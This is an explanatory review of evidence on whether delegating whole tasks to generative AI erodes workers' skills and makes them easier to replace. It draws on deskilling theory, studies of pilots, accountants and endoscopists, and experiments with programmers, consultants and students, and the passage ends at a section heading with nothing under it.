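# Does handing whole tasks to AI make a worker easier to replace? Evidence on deskilling and substitution

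## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Office workers who use generative AI, software that produces text, code or analysis on request, differ in how much of a task they hand over to it. An analyst and a colleague might each have to produce a monthly sales report for their manager. The analyst uploads the figures, asks an AI system for the complete report, skims it and sends it on. The colleague uses the same system to clean the data and draft the charts, but decides which changes in sales need explaining, checks the AI's explanations against what the regional offices say, and writes the conclusions. The two reports may look similar, and in some months the analyst's may be better.

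The claim is that the analyst still becomes easier to replace than the colleague, because handing over the thinking erodes the ability that justified the salary, or keeps it from developing. An article in Fortune (2026) gave executives a version of this claim, warning that firms may lose their own expertise if staff work like the consultants it calls "self-automators". The claim combines several propositions, some of which could be true while others are false.

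### Delegation, engaged use and replacement

Wholesale delegation means giving AI a whole task, including the analysis and the judgement of the result, and passing on its output largely unchanged. Engaged use means using AI while still framing the problem, questioning the output or doing part of the work. Much of the literature calls engaged use "augmentation". Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, describes augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user.

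Much real work falls somewhere in between. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far AI agents could take over the tasks in different occupations, uses a four-level scale: no meaningful role for AI, augmentation, partial delegation and full delegation. At the augmentation level, a human still performs the task and produces the output, with AI helping at each step. The index rates what was technically feasible with publicly available agents in October 2026, regardless of what employers do or the law allows. But wholesale delegation is something a person does, and people can fully delegate a task that AI does badly or keep doing one that it does well. Similarly, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that whether AI automates a task or collaborates on it depends on both the tool's design and how the user chooses to work with it.

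A worker is easier to replace the less their employer would lose by swapping them for someone or something else. Someone who writes a sales report, for example, might be replaced by another worker at similar pay, by a cheaper worker (perhaps a junior using the same AI system), or by the AI itself, with the post left empty. Evidence for one kind of replacement does not necessarily apply to another.

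*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) reviews an experiment by Campero and colleagues that illustrates replacement by a cheaper worker. The experimenters asked 200 programmers to reproduce a web page and gave half of them an AI model that wrote the code. The programmers with AI finished about 30% faster. Then 50 people who were not programmers tried the same task with the AI, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as the professionals. The professionals had not lost any skill, but more people could now do the task, and the newcomers would accept lower pay. The task was small, though, and anyone can see whether two web pages match, while a wrong explanation for a fall in sales is much harder to spot.

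### Deskilling of people and deskilling of jobs

Writers use "deskilling" to mean several things. Crowston and Bolici define it as a fall in the skill that the remaining human work requires, and they also describe workers who lose the chance to maintain or develop what they know. From here on, deskilling means a person's loss of a skill they once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the tasks the person would have learned it from. Job deskilling is a fall in the skill a job requires, regardless of what the worker can do.

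*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians' version of this vocabulary to Berzin and Topol, who added the risk of mis-skilling, in which a person picks up flawed skills by accepting AI errors without checking them. This can happen to an experienced clinician as easily as to a trainee. It could also happen to the analyst after a year of reading plausible but wrong explanations of why sales move.

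Each of these can occur alone. An analyst may forget how to break down a fall in revenue while the job still requires that skill, which is deskilling without job deskilling. Campero's programmers faced the reverse, job deskilling without deskilling. Never-skilling can also be harmless. Autor and Manyika remark that most new drivers will never have to master a clutch, and few of those drivers are worse off, because the car reliably does that work.

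Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, looked only at what jobs require. They used data for 2011 to 2025 from O*NET, a US database of the abilities, skills and knowledge that occupations require. Within occupations, the capabilities most exposed to AI tended to show rising proficiency requirements, but the more exposed occupations also came to require a narrower range of capabilities overall. The effect on replaceability is unclear, because higher proficiency requirements shrink the field of candidates, while a narrower job is easier to describe to a successor. These findings are associations in job requirements, so they don't show what any individual worker has lost or kept.

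### Braverman, Taylor and Zuboff

The idea that employers reorganise work to pay less for it is much older than AI. Its best-known modern statement is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which starts from an observation Charles Babbage made in 1832. An employer who has one person make the whole product must pay for someone able to do the hardest part, but an employer who divides the work can give each part to someone with just enough skill to do it. Braverman's example is the slaughterhouse, where work on the hide alone had nine positions at eight different rates of pay.

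The other half of the argument concerns knowledge. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", spent twenty-six years from 1880 experimenting with metal cutting and recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. A machinist at a lathe had to set about twelve variables, including the speed, the depth of cut and the shape of the tool. Taylor turned the test results into a slide rule that gave the best combination, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it instead of using their own judgement. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which management gathers what the workers know, does the planning itself, and uses its monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step. The purpose, in Braverman's words, was "to cheapen the worker by decreasing his training and enlarging his output".

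Like Taylor's machinists, the analyst no longer plans the work and is left with uploading and forwarding. But the analyst may have handed over the planning without being asked, while the machinists did not give it up voluntarily. The analyst's knowledge also does not automatically go to a planning office; it may go to the employer, the AI company, or nobody.

John Bellamy Foster, who defends Braverman's book, lists its many critics' main charges in an introduction to the 1998 edition. They say it overstated deskilling and neglected reskilling, gave too little attention to workers' outlook and resistance, and treated Taylorism as permanent when it was one stage among several. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) added theoretical, empirical and methodological criticisms, and used the computerisation of clerical work as a central test. Attewell and Rule had earlier found both deskilling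 and upgrading, and could not easily say which was more common (cited in Crowston and Bolici, *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*). Studies of occupational statistics mostly pointed to a modest rise in average skill. Braverman himself thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily forces workers into more menial labour, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out.

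These objections seriously weaken the claim that deskilling is a general law of work, but they weaken the mechanism less. Average skill can rise across an economy as new technical jobs open up, even while people in particular jobs lose the part of the work they were paid for.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of offices and factories that were moving to computers, distinguishes two effects of information technology. According to Zuboff's website, the technology can automate work, replacing human effort with a more continuous and controllable process. It also "informates", meaning that it records the work it carries out and so makes previously opaque activity visible and shareable. Crowston and Bolici cite Zuboff's case of a paper mill where automation enlarged the jobs of production workers, who could control more of the process and took on some of the managers'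 functions. A stored conversation in which the AI builds the sales report could teach the analyst how to analyse sales, but it could also show a manager how to get the report without the analyst.

### Four links

For wholesale delegation itself to make the analyst easier to replace, at least one of three routes must be open. The most familiar route has two links, so the evidence has to bear on four in all:

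1. **Skill:** delegation leaves the worker less able than engaged use would have done, whether through deskilling or never-skilling.
2. **Value:** the missing skill was what made the worker valuable to the employer.
3. **Knowledge:** delegated work passes what the worker knows to the employer or the AI.
4. **Inference:** managers or colleagues read delegation as a sign that the worker is dispensable.

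The claim requires that a worker who hands whole tasks to AI lose more skill than a colleague who stays engaged while using it. If both lose skill at a similar rate, there is little difference between them for the claim to explain. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which sorts scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work, puts 21.3% of them under the erosion of workers' capabilities and attributes 97% of those to augmentation. These figures count scenarios, so they don't show how often workers lose skill, but they do warn against assuming that the engaged colleague's skills are safe. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) likewise argues that a workflow can qualify as augmentation when a firm introduces it but stop qualifying later if it wears down the workers' skill and control.

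For the claim to be true, the skills a worker loses must be the ones that make the worker valuable to the employer. Suppose the analyst's value to the company comes from knowing which regional manager books sales early and from having the sales director's trust. Losing fluency in statistics would then matter little to the employer, and a successor with excellent statistics would still be a poor substitute.

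Either knowledge or inference alone can make a worker easier to replace, even without any loss of skill. An analyst whose skills are intact may have written such thorough instructions for the AI that a newcomer can use them. A manager may decide that anyone who delegates adds nothing, and act on that belief even if it is wrong. So the claim could be true even if delegation leaves skill intact, and showing that delegation destroys skill would not be enough to establish it.

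### Selection and the missing comparison

If a survey found that people who delegate whole tasks to AI lose their jobs more often, that would be consistent with the claim, but also with delegation doing them no harm.

One reason is that the features that make work easy to delegate also make it easy to automate. *When Does AI Augment Work?* describes the work best suited to delegation as high-volume, procedurally defined and verifiable. If the sales report fits that description, the company can automate it whether or not anyone delegated it first, and the colleague's careful engagement will not save their job.

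Workers who delegate tasks to AI also differ from those who don't. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models delegation as a rational choice in which workers decide whether to hand over a task and how much effort to spend checking the output, based on personal trade-offs that the employer's standards may not reflect. In this model, delegators are not a random sample, because workers who find a task hard or dull have more reason to delegate it. Autor and Manyika observe that experts tend to use chatbots to test and develop ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles. People who already expect to be dismissed may also stop putting effort into their work, which would reverse the direction of causation.

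In an invented example, replacing the analyst would cost the employer £5,000 in lost output and training, and replacing the colleague would cost £20,000. Delegation may explain only part of that £15,000 gap. If the analyst would have cost only £7,000 to replace even after years of engaged use, because of weaker initial skills or more routine tasks, then delegation explains £2,000 of the gap and the prior differences explain £13,000. The £7,000 is the counterfactual, the outcome for the same person under the other way of working, and nobody can observe it directly.

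Labour economists faced this problem when offices adopted computers. Workers who used them earned noticeably more, and one explanation was that computers made them more productive. DiNardo and Pischke, in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, used three large German surveys and found a pay gap for computer users similar to the American one. The same method also showed large gaps for workers who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who sat down at work. The pencil gap arose because better-paid people tended to have jobs that used pencils, not because pencils raised their wages. A later study, *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again*, followed workers and their employers over time in North American data and still found a computer-use premium of almost 4%. Ignoring differences between workers more than doubled the estimate, and so did ignoring differences between workplaces.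 Workplaces matter for delegation to AI too, since a firm that pushes its staff to delegate may already be planning to employ fewer of them.

Researchers can test whether delegating to AI weakens skills by randomly assigning some people to delegate and others to stay engaged, then testing everyone without AI. Random assignment keeps existing differences between people who choose to delegate and those who don't from biasing the result. Replacement is harder to study this way because it can take years, and an employer is unlikely to let researchers randomly assign how its staff work for that long. Employment records cover those years but seldom show how a given person used AI. Even the AI companies' own logs are ambiguous. Anthropic notes, in a caveat quoted by HR Dive, that a request for a full memo looks like automation in its data even if the user then edits the memo heavily.

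## What happens to experienced workers' skills when a machine takes over the task

Experienced workers already have the skill that delegation is supposed to erode, so deskilling should be easiest to see in them. The usual test is how well a person does the task without the machine, and researchers have tried versions of it on pilots, accountants and doctors. In most cases the machine took over only part of the task, which is closer to engaged use than to handing over the whole task. None of the main studies compared workers who handed over everything with colleagues who stayed engaged.

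### How a skill fades without use

Suppose an analyst who prepares a monthly sales report used to work out why revenue fell, but has left that to AI for a year. With less practice, the analyst finds the steps harder to recall. The analyst also makes fewer mistakes, and so has fewer to learn from. An analyst who blames a bad month on a price rise, then hears from a regional manager that a warehouse had closed, will probably ask about warehouses next time. If the AI makes the same error, the analyst learns less from the correction, if there is one, because the analyst never held the mistaken view.

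Catching errors also gets harder, because judging an explanation takes much of the same knowledge as producing one. The analyst may not notice any of this, since the reports still look good. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who relied more on AI got worse at spotting its errors but stayed just as confident.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review evidence that tools can either weaken or improve their users' skills. Habitual users of GPS navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. They suggest that generative AI might differ from calculators because it can also do the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the person, though they treat this as a hypothesis with little support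 so far. If it is right, the damage would come mainly from handing over the thinking, which is a premise of the claim that handing whole tasks to AI makes workers easier to replace.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in industrial plants and aircraft whose operators had become supervisors. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they still rely on operators to do whatever could not be automated, including taking over when the system fails. That requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both depend on regular practice, which operators no longer get once the process is automated.

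Taking over from the machine tends to be harder than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong, so the operator may need more skill than before. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that later operators would not have those skills.

A more reliable system makes the problem worse because the operator steps in less often. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in an economic model of which workers a profit-maximising firm keeps engaged. Workers lose fallback skill, the human skill an organisation keeps for cases in which AI fails or cannot be used. Whether that loss matters to the employer depends on how often such cases arise and how much they cost.

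### Pilots and accountants

Autopilots had been doing much of airline pilots' flying for decades when Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

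The experiment measured skill directly, but it had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. It can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, or whether they had ever been good at these tasks. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This may reflect a difference between delegating and staying engaged, but the less attentive pilots may have been weaker to begin with.

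The accounting case comes closer to handing over a whole task. In 2018, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system went away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) uses the case of an accounting firm to explain how such a loss builds up. Relying on the software made staff and managers complacent. Staff then paid less attention to what the software was doing, to whether its output was right and to their own competence, and came to rely on it even more.

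The researchers relied on what people at one firm told them and on what happened when the software changed. They did not test the accountants' skills before and after, and they had no similar firm without the software for comparison. Some of the people who knew the manual process may also have left over the decade, so part of the loss may be the firm's rather than any individual's. The case still shows that a skill can disappear without anyone noticing while the software works. During those years, its loss apparently did not make the accountants less useful to their employer.

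### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence on AI concerns endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 of them at four Polish centres. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

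The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

These figures measure performance on real patients, which makes them stronger evidence than self-reports. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the result. For example, the workload increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking during each examination. Doctors may have looked more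 quickly when the clinics were busier.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in some ways after the adjustments. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which Margondai and colleagues note is difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, lost skill, or a new group of patients with fewer adenomas.

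The detection rate also fell more among the five women, by 15.1 percentage points (from 37.5% to 22.4%), than among the 14 men, whose 2.9-point decline could be chance. Rates fell further at centres where they had started higher. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to drop back even if nothing else changes.

### Less skill or less effort

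Even if unaided detection really fell, the doctors may still have had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which would be a decline in vigilance more than in knowledge.

Performance can fall sharply when workers use AI, even if they have lost no skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers had evidently not forgotten how to find these cancers, since they caught many of them when working alone. The sample was small, and the test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

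van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detection tool may practise detection less and put their attention into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors, in a reply to this and other letters, said their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

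Whether working with AI has weakened a doctor's attention or their skill matters for how easily they can be replaced. A doctor who has stopped looking as carefully may recover within days of working without AI, while one who no longer recognises an adenoma would need retraining.

The Polish doctors also did most of the examination themselves. They steered the camera, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI only marked places to look. If the fall in their unaided performance is real and AI caused it, people can get worse at doing a task without AI even while they still do most of the work. That would support the general worry about deskilling but weaken the contrast between the analyst and the colleague.

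### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also co-wrote. The newer study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, estimated by eye.

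| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and this was the only statistically significant change. Once the AI was gone, neither group's performance differed reliably from its starting level. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse than before and three did better.

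This study also measured performance directly, and again the doctors received help with one part of the task. It compared each doctor only with themselves and had no parallel group who never used AI. Because the study took years, growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the newer doctors. Given the uncertainty in the results, the experienced group's detection rate could have fallen to roughly 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

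Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023 at a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI. However, the researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random, and three more years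 of practice may have offset some deskilling. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they called the evidence too varied for definitive conclusions.

A temporary loss of skill would support the claim less than a lasting one, since an employer could restore the skill by having staff work without AI for a while. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on unaided skill after AI use, and classed its result as a signal that needs confirmation. The Norwegian and Japanese results are further reason to treat it cautiously.

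### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

In one radiation oncology case, the AI does more of the work, producing a complete first plan for a patient's cancer treatment that staff can review and adjust. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced the tool. They were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the radiation plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and ran 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

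With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. Over the same months, some staff began to check less. One dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and they named the effect "intuition rust".

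By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers then asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without the AI. They finished it but took longer than they used to. This informal exercise was the study's only test of unaided skill, and it had no comparison group. The slower work might partly reflect being out of the habit or taking part in a workshop. The rest of the evidence on lost skill is mostly self-reports from people with whom the researchers were discussing skill loss.

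Some of these specialists approved the AI's plans for routine cases with little scrutiny, which is close to delegating the whole task. Others ignored the AI's plan when a patient's anatomy was unusual. The study did not compare the skills of specialists who delegated more with those who delegated less, so it can't show whether the quick approvers lost more skill.

The specialists also worried about their standing. One speculated that managers might come to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI". The hospital did not start treating clinicians this way during the study. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that their participants feared keeping a job that had lost its meaning more than they feared being replaced.

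### What workers report about themselves

Office workers are closest to the analyst's situation, but the evidence on experienced ones is weaker. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Those more confident in the AI reported doing less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported doing more. Lee is quoted in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, as finding it plausible that high confidence in AI lowers the effort people perceive.

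The survey measured how much thinking people said they did, not how well they could do the task alone. It had no comparison group working without AI and did not follow anyone over time. People may also trust AI more on easy tasks, which call for less critical thinking anyway. The 936 uses ranged from small requests to larger pieces of work, so the survey does not separate the effect of handing over whole tasks from that of smaller uses. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that early studies of generative AI have not established a persistent decline after the assistance ends.

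In a US survey from June 2026, cited by Lenharo, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These worries are weak evidence of actual loss, particularly if people are poor at noticing their own decline. They may even protect some skill, because worried people can choose to practise. One specialist in Ehsan and colleagues' study made at least one treatment plan a week without the AI to avoid losing skills.

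## Experiments comparing full delegation with engaged use

Two studies come close to comparing people who hand over a whole task with people who stay involved while using the same AI. One observed software developers learning a new tool, and the other consultants solving a business problem. In both, participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated the whole task may have already differed from those who stayed involved. Other experiments partly avoid this problem by giving people different tools.

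### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution to both tasks on request.

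Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven concepts from the tasks and tested whether participants could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.01). The AI users took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while every AI user finished. The quiz gap was widest on debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin think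 that people without AI learned by fixing their own mistakes.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI users and identified six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
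| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the average score was about 33% for the 12 people in the three low-scoring patterns and about 69% for the 12 in the high-scoring patterns. The higher average was slightly above that of the participants who had no AI. If the way people used the AI caused the difference between the two groups, it would strongly support the idea that delegation reduces skill and engaged use does not.

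But people who delegated more did not always score lower. The iterative debuggers did worst, even though they sent the AI between 5 and 15 queries and took the longest. The two people with the highest average had the AI write their code, as the delegators did, and then asked about it. People who pasted in the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who typed it out by hand. Working out why the code worked may have mattered more than producing it. Similarly, an analyst who lets AI write the monthly sales report would learn little from retyping it, but might learn a lot from asking why the AI attributed the fall in revenue to a price rise.

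Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual participant can change an average a lot. People who found the library confusing also had more reason to keep asking the AI for fixes, and they might have scored badly without it. Anthropic states that the analysis of patterns does not establish a causal link. The randomly assigned halves also differed slightly, with six people in the group without AI getting full marks on an earlier check of related knowledge, compared with three in the AI group.

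*Opinionated Read*, a software engineer's critique on sicpers.info, objects that a quiz taken straight after the task tests recall, and asks what a quiz a day or a week later would have shown. It also points out that among developers with one to three years' experience, AI users were much faster and did not score significantly lower. However, the study included only four such developers, so this is weak evidence either way.

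### Consultants choosing a brand

The study of consultants is *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (December 2025), a working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues. Walsh describes the task in *3 ways to use AI*. The researchers gave 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company. Each participant had to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one brand for investment, and could use a system built on GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the correct brand and on how persuasive it was.

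They also recorded nearly 5,000 interactions with the AI and interviewed the consultants afterwards. They classified the interactions by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it, as four of the researchers explain in the Fortune article that warned executives about "self-automators" (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*).

- **Cyborgs** (60%) decided what to do but gave the AI a large say in how. They worked with it throughout, breaking the problem into parts and challenging its answers.
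- **Centaurs** (14%) kept both decisions and used the AI for specific jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.
- **Self-automators** (27%) left both to the AI.

The self-automators closely fit the definition of wholesale delegation. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes them as putting all the data into a single prompt and finishing the whole problem in one or two interactions. Of this group, 44% (about 29 people, or 12% of all the consultants) changed nothing in the AI's output, and the rest made superficial edits.

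Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the correct brand. Cyborgs were less accurate than centaurs, even though they engaged with the AI much more. Some cyborgs asked it to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer, so frequent exchanges with an AI do not guarantee independent judgement. Accuracy also depended on how often GPT-4 was wrong, and the self-automators would have been as accurate as anyone if it had always picked the correct brand. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, while the self-automators' memos were less persuasive.

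The researchers concluded that centaurs deepened their business expertise, that cyborgs kept theirs and learned to work with AI, and that self-automators gained neither kind of skill. Published accounts of the study mention interviews and interaction records, but no test of what the consultants could do without AI. The conclusion about skill is therefore partly circular, because the same records are used as evidence that someone handed over the analysis and that they learned nothing from it. At most, the self-automators missed a chance to learn, and the researchers did not show that they became worse at their jobs.

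Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that they chose the name "self-automators" to raise awareness that copying material into an AI and passing on the result can lead to automation over time. The study did not test this prediction about replacement. The researchers think self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices than the 27% they observed, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew they were being studied.

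### Assigning people different tools

Researchers can randomly give some people a tool that supplies answers and others a tool that makes them do more of the work, rather than letting participants choose.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same AI model but gave hints instead of solutions.

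Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the textbook group, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Bastani and colleagues think students used the unrestricted GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. The practice results alone would have misled a teacher about how much the GPT Base students were learning.

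This is stronger causal evidence than the comparisons between developers or consultants, because the students did not choose their tool. But Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that assigning a tool does not determine how students use it. A student can click through hints without thinking, or check every step of a complete solution. In the experiments Fan reviewed, three research teams randomised the kind of help people received, but none randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. Fan also notes that the lack of a detectable loss with GPT Tutor suggests, but does not prove, that the design prevented harm.

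The students were also learning mathematics for the first time, so their lower exam scores are evidence of never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place. Someone who has written sales reports for ten years could respond differently to the same tool.

### Performance just after AI is removed

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on tasks many of them could already do. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, two using fraction problems and one using reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance exam. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

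| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by asking it for answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short pretest taken without AI. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

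Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems alone, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Both groups and the people without AI had done about equally well on the pretest. The researchers conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who ask for answers, but note that this part of the analysis does not necessarily show causation.

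The remaining 12% (37 people) said they had not used the AI at all. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the people who never had access to AI solved 77%. AI can hardly explain that difference, since neither group relied on it. More likely, people who choose not to use an available AI tend to be more able or determined, in ways that three easy pretest questions did not detect. Some of the answer-seekers' low score likewise probably reflects lower ability or determination, not the effect of using AI.

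Participants are also unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and they could skip a problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels like more effort after getting instant answers. The people without AI had also just had more practice. Neither explanation requires a lasting loss of skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

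Online experiments also depend on participants not using AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and the researchers later used screen recordings to check. If some of Liu and colleagues' participants also cheated, the measured gap could be too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

### A business problem with the AI taken away

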